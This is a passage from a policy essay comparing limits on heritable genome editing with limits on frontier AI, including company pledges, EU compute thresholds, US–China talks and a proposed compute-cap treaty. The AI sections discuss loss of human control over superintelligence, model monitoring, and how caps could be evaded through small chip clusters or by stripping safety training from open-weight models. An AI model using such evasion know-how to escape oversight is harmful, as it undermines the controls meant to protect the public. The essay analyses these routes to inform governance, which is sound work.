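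The broadest survey, published in 2020 by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues, found relevant policies in 96 of 106 countries, according to *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*. Seventy-five of those 96 prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly allowed them. The 70 countries mentioned in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) are probably the same group without the five with exceptions. Many of the laws predate gene editing and do not mention it, so a court might have to decide whether they apply. In 2024 South Africa issued research guidelines that set conditions for heritable editing. Critics read them as the first official permission anywhere, although the country's health statute still appeared to forbid such editing.

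In the United States the prohibition is a clause in the annual budget for agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2015 Congress has forbidden the FDA to spend money on acknowledging any application for a trial that uses human embryos with deliberate, inheritable changes to their DNA. The 2026 text, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2025), adds that the agency must treat such an application as never received. This wording is meant to stop a trial from going ahead by default, because a trial may normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives an application unless the agency objects.

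The clause therefore restricts the regulator, and clinics cannot proceed because they cannot get the permission they need. This explains why *Comparative analysis* finds no formal American law against the practice, while NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) calls it illegal.

The prohibition has survived so far, although it expires every year and its opponents need only persuade Congress to omit it once. A House subcommittee omitted it in May 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks. The current version became law on 12 November 2025, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 5371*. The House bill for fiscal 2027, as the U.S. Congress printed it, repeats the clause word for word, and Seed Today's *House approves FY27 agriculture spending bill* reports that the House passed the bill with the clause intact.

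Akin's *The Midterms Reset the FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that the Senate had not passed any of its 2027 spending bills by late November. According to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, and the White House budget office was preparing for another lasting until 31 March. Stopgap laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the clause stays in force while Congress delays. The Democratic majorities that take over in January could revisit such conditions, but their main budget disputes with the administration are about control of spending. Few legislators would gain votes by allowing gene-edited babies, and this inertia has kept the clause in force for eleven years.

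Every year since 1996, Congress has also renewed a clause that bars federal money for research that harms or destroys human embryos. The clause keeps publicly funded American laboratories out of most embryo editing. It does not restrict private money, so companies and donors pay for much of the work that continues, and federal agencies have less say over how it is done.

### He Jiankui's experiment

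In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and tried to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of the virus use to enter cells. The girls had little to gain, because clinics can keep a father's virus from infecting the embryo by washing his sperm. The data also showed that the edits did not reproduce the natural variant that protects against HIV. A third edited child was born the following year.

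Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some tried to dissuade him. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello, who advised one of his companies, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018 and expressed disapproval. None of them is publicly known to have alerted the Chinese authorities. The experiment became public when a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found its entry in a trial registry, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong.

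A profession can enforce a limit only if its members report violations, and these scientists had no agreed place to report one. In 2021 the World Health Organization published a governance framework that proposed a confidential reporting channel and a review after three years. The review had not appeared by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, which describes global governance as fragmented and largely voluntary.

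The *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, first praised the births as a breakthrough, then deleted the article. Within days the government ordered the work to stop. Investigators concluded in January 2019 that He Jiankui had evaded supervision in pursuit of fame and used a forged ethics approval, and his university dismissed him. That December a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences.

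The court convicted the three of practising medicine illegally, because the Chinese guidelines against using edited embryos carried no criminal penalty. Since March 2021, implanting an edited embryo has itself been a crime in China, punishable by up to seven years in prison. National ethics guidelines repeated the ban on clinical use in 2024.

The prosecution probably discouraged imitators. In 2019 the Russian geneticist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent a form of inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have started a pregnancy.

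Punishing researchers after a trial does not fix the checks that should come before it. El Demócrata's *Despiden a investigadores en China tras muerte en ensayo de edición genética* (2026) reports a recent Chinese case involving non-heritable editing, in which a six-year-old girl died in March 2025, a week after treatment. The hospital's ethics committee had approved the trial without all the safety documents it had requested, and the researchers left her death out of their paper in *Nature*. Two of them lost their posts in November 2026.

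### From a lone scientist to funded companies

He Jiankui wanted recognition from other scientists, so they could punish him by withholding it. Scientists' disapproval has less effect on a company whose investors want a product. According to Undark, three start-ups were considering pregnancies with edited embryos in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics in New York.

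Preventive, Harrington's company in San Francisco, has raised $30 million, according to *Otroci po naročilu*, an article on the Slovenian parenting website Bibaleze. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Preventive has considered doing early research in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. Harrington says it has no current plans to implant embryos and will publish its safety results, good or bad, before considering a trial.

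Origin tests its editing tools on cells from donated embryos. Tie told NPR that she hopes to gather enough evidence to persuade Congress to drop the budget clause. In a journal article, she also asks for public funding and a regulatory route to clinical use, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. By campaigning openly to change the law, Origin is treating it as binding. A firm that moved to a lightly regulated country would be a greater danger to the restriction. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist interviewed by NPR, fears "genome-editing tourism", in which couples travel to clinics in such countries.

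Scientific societies have tried to act before the companies do. On 27 May 2025 three organisations representing scientists and businesses in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) proposes stronger legal bans, no funding or academic rewards for unsanctioned work, and restricted access to equipment and materials. The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out. The three groups repeated the call that November in response to commercial efforts, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

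Their members have their own reasons to want the moratorium. Many of them develop treatments for patients, and the statement warns that premature embryo editing could damage the credibility of the whole field. They would lose money and public trust in a scandal even if they had no part in it. Their support for the restriction is therefore fairly dependable, at least until embryo editing looks respectable enough for them to enter the business.

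As of early December 2026, no company is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo. But no inspector looks for such pregnancies, and an edited child would look like any other. The first case became public because the scientist responsible registered it and wanted credit. An overseas clinic could offer patients privacy, although it would have to advertise somehow to find them.

### Until it is safe, or for good?

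Opponents of heritable editing agree that it should be forbidden today but disagree on how long. The Oviedo Convention makes no exception for safe editing, but *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a 2018 review, found that most professional statements opposed heritable editing "at the current time", which leaves open what should happen later.

In 2017 a committee of the American national academies went further and said that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions. He Jiankui cited its report in support of his project. His experiment plainly failed the committee's conditions, but nobody was responsible for telling him so before he began.

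After his announcement, the Hong Kong summit's organisers judged trials too risky for the moment but said it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials", according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. Four months later, a group including Eric Lander and two pioneers of CRISPR, Zhang Feng and Emmanuelle Charpentier, called in *Nature* for a moratorium of fixed length, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself.

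The case for a temporary ban is that the main objection to heritable editing is safety, which may one day be resolved. Standard CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, and in embryos this has caused large unintended changes, including the loss of whole chromosomes. Base editing, a newer method, changes a single letter without such a cut. Hunt reports that two studies published in 2026 used it on human embryos with unprecedented precision. She quotes Amander Clark, a biologist not involved in the studies, who thought embryo editing was a non-starter six years earlier but now thinks it could be used therapeutically in future. The method is not ready for that yet. According to a headline in *Chemical & Engineering News*, listed by ISCT, base editing in embryos "fixes some mutations and creates others".

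Other objections would remain even if editing became perfectly accurate. *Bioethical issues in genome editing by CRISPR-Cas9 technology* lists the use of editing for enhancement, a revival of eugenics (attempts to breed "better" people), and the impossibility of asking future children for consent. The Global Observatory for Genome Editing, an academic network, wants a charter on human dignity to guide the technology, according to Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* (2025). Tie answers that it would be unethical not to pursue a technology that proved safe and could spare people from disease. The consent objection is the weakest, since nobody consents to the genes they are born with. Enhancement is a more serious worry because some supporters of embryo editing openly want smarter and stronger children, though Tie rules out that use.

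Britain's experience is some evidence that one exception does not have to lead to another. In 2015 it legalised mitochondrial donation, which replaces a small set of genes outside the cell's nucleus with a donor's. *Legal reflections* predicted that this would lead Britain to permit editing of genes in the nucleus, but Britain still forbids it.

The vague "not yet" has helped the restriction last, because people who would never accept edited children and people who only want better data can support the same rule. But the two groups will disagree as the methods improve. The moratorium's supporters have also proposed how long it should last without saying what would count as safe. In August, Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argued for a ban lasting "at least the next 10 years". Tim Hunt heads the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which had already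 called for a ten-year moratorium fifteen months earlier. If the ten years restart whenever someone repeats the call, companies will reasonably suspect that the ban is meant to be permanent.

A safety test for heritable editing would be hard to write. Animal and laboratory studies can rule out some dangers, but only the lives of edited children, and eventually of their own children, could show whether editing is safe over a lifetime and across generations. Any approval would therefore rest on incomplete evidence. If governments do not decide in advance how much evidence is enough, a company or a permissive regulator may decide for everyone.

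### Has anyone wanted it enough?

Most couples who risk passing on a disease can already avoid doing so without editing, by conceiving through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), having the embryos tested and implanting one without the harmful mutation. If one parent has a single copy of a mutation, and one copy is enough to cause disease, each embryo has a 50% chance of not inheriting it, so a couple with three embryos has a one-in-eight chance that all three are affected. Editing is the only way to have a healthy child genetically related to both parents when every embryo would inherit the disease, for instance because both parents have two copies of a harmful variant. Such couples are very rare. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, told TecnoAndroid that editing would help "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction".

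Couples who produce few embryos are less likely to have an unaffected one. Ian Watts, a Californian engineer who carries the mutation for a degenerative nerve disease, obtained eight chromosomally normal embryos with his partner after three rounds of IVF, and only three were free of the mutation. Nicole Ezra, who had most of her large intestine removed at 13 because of an inherited condition, told NPR that years of treatment had produced one healthy embryo, which she miscarried. She and her husband have invested in Origin and donated three affected embryos to its research. People like them give the companies a sympathetic cause, but there are too few of them to support a large industry.

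Even the Chinese couples in He Jiankui's 2018 experiment may have joined mainly for fertility treatment rather than gene editing. China barred people with HIV from such treatment, and He Jiankui offered it free.

Demand for enhancement could be far larger. According to Undark, IVF accounted for about 96,000 American births in 2023. Companies already sell tests that rank embryos by predicted height or IQ. Editing cannot yet produce these traits, because thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on them and scientists do not understand how the variants interact. Most wealthy parents who might pay for an "improved" child therefore cannot buy the service they want, and no government has yet had to enforce the restriction against a clinic with a long waiting list.

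## Limits on artificial intelligence

Unlike embryo editing, artificial intelligence has paying customers, and armies want it too. No treaty limits how capable an AI system may be. The existing limits are company promises, national and European rules, and a few understandings between governments. Several of these have already changed.

### Pledges that companies rewrote

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. It promised not to pursue weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". In February 2025 it deleted that promise along with the rest of its list of forbidden applications. It now promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A weapons contract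 that would clearly have broken the old promise is therefore acceptable under the new principles if Google supervises the work properly. Its executives partly attributed the change to global competition in AI, in which they wanted democracies to lead.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has narrowed its promise to pause development. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to meet its own safety requirements. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The promise now depends on how close Anthropic's rivals are as well as on its own safety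 work, so it no longer applies in a tight race, when a pause would hurt the company most.

Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months, and Anthropic's less than two and a half years. Japan had to give two years' notice before it could build beyond the naval limits, but a company can change its own policy at any time. One can defend Anthropic's revision as honest, since a promise that a company would not keep under pressure misleads everyone who relies on it. But the revision also confirms that one competitor's promise is weak if the others have promised nothing.

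Governments can withdraw rules just as quickly. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later.

### A threshold that officials can revise

The European Union's AI Act uses a similar numerical threshold but lets officials change it. Developers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. If a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can still train and sell the model, so the threshold adds duties but does not cap training.

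Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold as technology changes, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object to an amendment, and they can extend this to six. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is dangerous enough in other respects. The amendment process resembles the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, because officials can change a number without renegotiating the whole law. However, they can raise the threshold as well as lower it, and companies whose ordinary products pass 10²⁵ FLOP will press them to raise it.

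### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee to oversee these controls.

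The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders bans no AI system. It is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an auditor and a standard that suit it. The signatories did accept that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

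Little has visibly followed. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due by about 1 February 2027. The companies promised to meet regularly and set common standards, but they are not known to have published any by early December. Their promise has no legal force, and Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, has since resigned as its chief executive.

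### Washington and Beijing start talking

The American and Chinese governments announced an AI dialogue in September and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session that month.

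Bessent set out his hopes for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

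Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", although he had argued that regulation would help China win. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.

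Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two governments had scheduled the dialogue's next session for 27 November, but by early December there was no clear public record that it had taken place. The governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has yet given up anything it wanted to build.

### How a compute cap would work

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a far stricter limit, a treaty to stop AI from becoming much more capable than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long argued that such an AI would probably cause human extinction. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so their treaty starts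 with both countries and tries to bring in all the others.

The proposal's central rule is a compute cap, a limit on the number of calculations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Developers would need approval and monitoring to train with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could train freely below that range. Some models that were already public in 2025 had exceeded the cap. By the proposal's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

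The difficulty is that a FLOP buys more each year. Better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation, which researchers call algorithmic progress. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a fixed cap C after t years allows a model as capable as one that would have needed

C × gᵗ

at the start. At g = 3, five years of progress multiply the value of the cap by 3⁵, or 243. At g = 6 the factor is 6⁵, or 7,776. The last column below gives the cap that would be needed after five years to keep capability where it began.

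| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective size of the cap after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Cap needed after 5 years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 7.6 times | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 3 times | 27 times | 243 times | 4.1 × 10²¹ |
| 6 times | 6 times | 216 times | 7,776 times | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, twenty times the cap. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could lawfully match GPT-4 in less than three years. If it grows sixfold each year, that would take about twenty months. Efficiency gains made before the treaty starts also increase what a developer can do under the cap. If efficiency has tripled since Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025, a training run at their cap can now achieve nearly what DeepSeek-R1's training did then.

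Lowering the cap to keep up would soon make it impossible for inspectors to watch every machine that could exceed it. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so one chip would need more than sixty years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. After five years of threefold annual progress, the cap would have to be 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP to hold capability constant, and the same chip could reach that in about three months.

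### How fast does the cap erode?

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the gain was about four times a year. Later that year, Scher made a rough calculation from the scores of recent models and got figures as high as 60 times a year.

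Much of the spread comes from what each estimate includes. A small model can be trained on the answers of a larger one, which makes it look very efficient if the computation used for the larger model is not counted. Scher's high figure includes effects of this kind. They still matter for a cap, because existing large models would remain available for this training after the cap took effect.

A ban might slow the gains in training efficiency that erode it. Researchers usually test a promising method in bigger and bigger training runs, and a cap would rule out the largest ones. Companies would also spend less on research whose results they could not use at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) partly supports this argument. It attributes most of the efficiency gains since 2012 to methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run, and finds that small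 models gained much less. If so, historical rates overstate how fast efficiency would improve below 10²⁴ FLOP.

As the first row of the table shows, if a ban cut the yearly gain from 3 to 1.5 times, the cap would loosen about eightfold in five years instead of 243-fold. Starting with a cap ten times lower would offset only about two years of progress at the threefold rate, so over a long period the rate of progress matters far more than the initial cap.

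But a ban would also give researchers a strong reason to concentrate on small runs, the only ones they could still do. AI systems now do some of the research and would still run on permitted chips, so a fall in human effort might not slow progress as much as it once would have. Nobody has observed a cap of this kind, so I would not put much weight on any single estimate of the rate of progress. "A few times a year" is a reasonable guess for the recent past, but the rate under a ban could be well below that.

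### Why the proposal restricts research

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty banning research that advances frontier AI, rather than relying on the slowdown happening by itself. The treaty would also ban research that could defeat its verification, such as work on training a large model across scattered chips. Governments would enforce the ban through their own laws and check on each other by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

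Limits on research into training methods would be the hardest part of the plan to verify. A researcher can test an idea on a few chips and record it in a notebook. The biological weapons negotiators faced a similar problem in 1971, when the Americans and Soviets struck research out of the British draft. Interviews might expose a programme with hundreds of staff, as the visits to Biopreparat did, but they are unlikely to reveal three people working quietly at a university. The same mathematics is also used in medicine and weather forecasting, so officials would have to judge each project's purpose.

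The proposal needs these restrictions even if people sometimes evade them. Frontier research today depends on large teams that share results, publish papers and recruit openly. Forcing that work into secrecy would slow it, which would do more to sustain the cap than setting a lower initial limit.

The thresholds could also change. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement. Scher and colleagues require only a few countries to approve a change so that the council can react quickly. This should be faster than the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, but unlike that procedure, it gives each of two rivals a veto. If China wanted a lower cap and the United States refused, the old cap would stay in force but become less effective.

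### Finding the chips

AI chips are the best available point at which to enforce limits on AI. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the important AI chips. New chips would therefore be fairly easy to count at the factory, but those already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose searching for them with sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Their proposal would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

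The chip limit works well against forbidden training but less well against training that is only supposed to be monitored. Sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins, but only about two weeks to reach 10²², where monitoring is supposed to begin. Someone who stayed within the chip limit could therefore cross the lower threshold many times a year without being detected.

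Satellites would help detect the largest data centres, which draw hundreds of megawatts and need conspicuous cooling, but a violator would not need one that large. About 770 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month while drawing roughly a megawatt, which an ordinary industrial building can supply. Uranium enrichment similarly became harder for inspectors to detect when centrifuges replaced the huge early plants.

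Inspectors who find the chips must still determine how they are being used. Large training runs would be illegal, but inference, or running a model to answer users' questions, would stay legal. The distinction is blurred in practice because developers now improve models partly by having them produce many answers and training them on the best. Scher and colleagues want tamper-proof chips that can report how they are used, but until someone develops these, inspectors would need physical access. Companies and armies would resist that to protect their secrets, as the United States did when it rejected biological weapons inspections.

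The United States uses the same chokepoint to try to stay ahead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent over the internet. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the curbs could strain the détente. Rented access is also a problem for a treaty, because inspectors who know where a chip is may not know who is using it.

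Bessent said on 20 November that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), though he has an interest in saying so. If China builds its own complete chip industry, inspectors will have to count chips from a second supply chain, and no foreign government will be able to withhold them. Export controls probably slow China today, but they also give it a reason to weaken the chokepoint in the long run.

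### Models that anyone can copy

A compute cap also comes too late for models that people have already downloaded. A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone with suitable chips can then run the model, alter it or pass it on. Two of these "open-weight" models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times as much computation to train as Scher and colleagues would permit, and their developers cannot recall the copies.

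Adapting a downloaded model takes a small fraction of the computation used to create it, often far below 10²² FLOP. A group could therefore remove a model's safety training, or train it to do one dangerous task better, without coming near either threshold. After governments shut down Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, its customers kept their centrifuge designs but still needed uranium and specialised parts, whereas someone with published weights needs only chips and electricity.

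A cap could still serve its main purpose of preventing models far more capable than those already public, but models released before it started would remain available. Publishing a model's weights lets outside scientists study it closely and lets small countries use it without depending on an American company. These benefits make it unlikely that every government would agree to stop publication before a treaty was ready.

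### Companies as actors

States built nearly all the nuclear and biological weapons in the earlier cases, whereas private companies build the leading AI models. A treaty binds a company only through the government that controls it. CFCs also came from a few private chemical firms, but one of them, DuPont, earned about 2 per cent of its revenue from CFCs and stood to profit from the substitutes. More capable models are the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have no substitute to sell under a cap.

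AI company leaders can believe the danger is real and still keep building. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a vastly superior intelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, yet Meta continues to train frontier models. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a developer can hold back alone. It can "burn a lead", slowing down only as far as its advantage allows, or it can drop out and accept falling behind. Anthropic's 2023 promise could have required it to drop out, while its 2026 policy calls for restraint only when it has a lead.

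Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is fairly pessimistic that national law will stop companies within one country from racing. He has even less hope that countries will restrain one another, since no authority stands above them. He thinks national law should require AI companies to make a case for their safety at least as detailed as those now required for nuclear power and commercial flight.

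### Is the race a stag hunt?

Carlsmith argues that AI competition may be closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma that many people describe. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each could leave to catch a hare alone, but a hunter who trusts the other to stay has no reason to leave.

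His example has two countries, yours and a rival. If yours builds superintelligence while the rival holds back, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent. If the rival builds it first, the risk is 60 per cent, and if both go slowly, it is 10 per cent. He offers these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. If the rival is certain to rush, you may as well rush too, because winning brings both a lower risk and a world more to your liking. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 per cent, so in terms of the earlier model, the temptation payoff T falls below R, the reward for mutual restraint.

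Whether this works depends on how much a government dislikes its rival. Suppose a government values a future it leads at 1, extinction at 0, and a shared future halfway between its own leadership and the rival's. If it values a rival-led future at 0.5, the shared one is worth 0.75. Mutual restraint then has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, and rushing alone has 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The table repeats the calculation for more hostile governments. For the last column, I assume that if both race, each is equally likely to finish first.

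| Value of a rival-led future | Mutual restraint | Rushing while the rival holds back | How likely the rival's restraint must be for restraint to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.5 | 46 per cent |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 84 per cent |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | Never pays |

A government that sees its rival's victory as no better than extinction is in a prisoner's dilemma. One that merely dislikes the prospect will hold back if it is confident enough that the other side will too. Verification supplies that confidence, so a stag hunt still requires inspectors, but their job is to reassure governments that already want the agreement, which is easier than catching governments that want to cheat. Carlsmith also warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since both governments will race if each declares that the other certainly will.

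### The actor who denies the risk

Carlsmith himself raises the main objection, that someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will race whatever others do and would not want an agreement. Suppose a government puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent in every case and values a shared future at 0.75. Its expected value is 0.99 from rushing alone and about 0.74 from mutual restraint. Inspections will not change its mind, because it disputes the danger rather than the other side's honesty.

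Such disagreement is common. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything, so most evidently put the chance lower. VOA reports that Trump called AI "almost completely good" in Shenzhen and opposes any "globalist regulation" of it. He also told reporters that it "may be too super", and it is unclear from these remarks how probable a disaster would have to be for him to act. Congress is divided too. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, so an election could change American policy sharply in either direction.

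Whether a limit survives one government's denial of the risk depends on which government it is. A country without many chips could do little on its own, at least at first. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions and export controls against holdouts and, if those fail, disrupting their projects. They expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could absorb or suppress the remaining countries, which seems plausible for most of them. But it could not suppress the United States or China. If either government came to deny the risk, the other would have to keep restraining itself alone or return to the race. With better algorithms, more countries and companies could also break the limit, and each would have to be persuaded or watched.

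People who think AI is dangerous can still oppose international limits on it. Carlsmith supports building the ability to slow down, but he fears that international control would concentrate power over AI in very few hands or give authoritarian governments an advantage. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead, forgo some of AI's benefits and create some risk of authoritarian control, but they think a race would be worse. Their halt might have to last for decades, which makes the danger of concentrated power much harder to dismiss than in a short pause.

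### Smaller limits that suit each side

A narrower agreement could survive even if one government doubted the extinction risk, as long as the agreement served that government's interests. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants one of its models to attack foreign computers by accident and have the other government mistake this for an act of war. A working channel for communicating about incidents would serve both, whatever either believes about superintelligence. Shared testing methods would also help each government judge its own companies. The American and Russian crisis centres have outlived New START for much the same reason, since they cost little and require neither side to give up weapons.

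The understanding on military AI goes a little further. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Biden and Xi had affirmed in 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Every leader has a reason to prevent a machine from starting a war without their approval, so this promise is partly self-enforcing.

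The agreement is also very loose. VOA notes that it appears in none of the written statements from the talks, and neither "major" nor "involved" has an agreed meaning. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its enemies. A commander with seconds to respond might approve whatever the machine recommends. An outside observer cannot tell from a missile launch whether the person who authorised it had time to think.

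Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use his country's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree an AI safety "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, says that few people know what the pact would contain and that Burnham will probably begin with private talks. He needs the consent of both the United States and China, which are most likely to agree to something close to what they already want to do.

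## How treaties let states leave, and how often states do

AI companies could rewrite their safety pledges whenever they liked, but a state that wants to leave a treaty has to follow rules, most of which it accepted when it joined. Those rules determine how much warning the other parties get and, occasionally, whether the state can leave at all.

### The general law of exit

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since January 1980, sets out the basic rules for leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a party may leave in the way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which consists of practices that states consistently follow and regard as binding.

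Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. It must give at least twelve months' notice. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has no exit clause, and a state that left it would gain little because most lawyers think customary law now forbids every state to use chemical or biological weapons.

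Some states have left organisations whose rules had no provision for leaving. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) cites Indonesia, which left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies, which had earlier left the World Health Organization. They all returned within a few years and agreed to be treated as if they had only stopped taking part.

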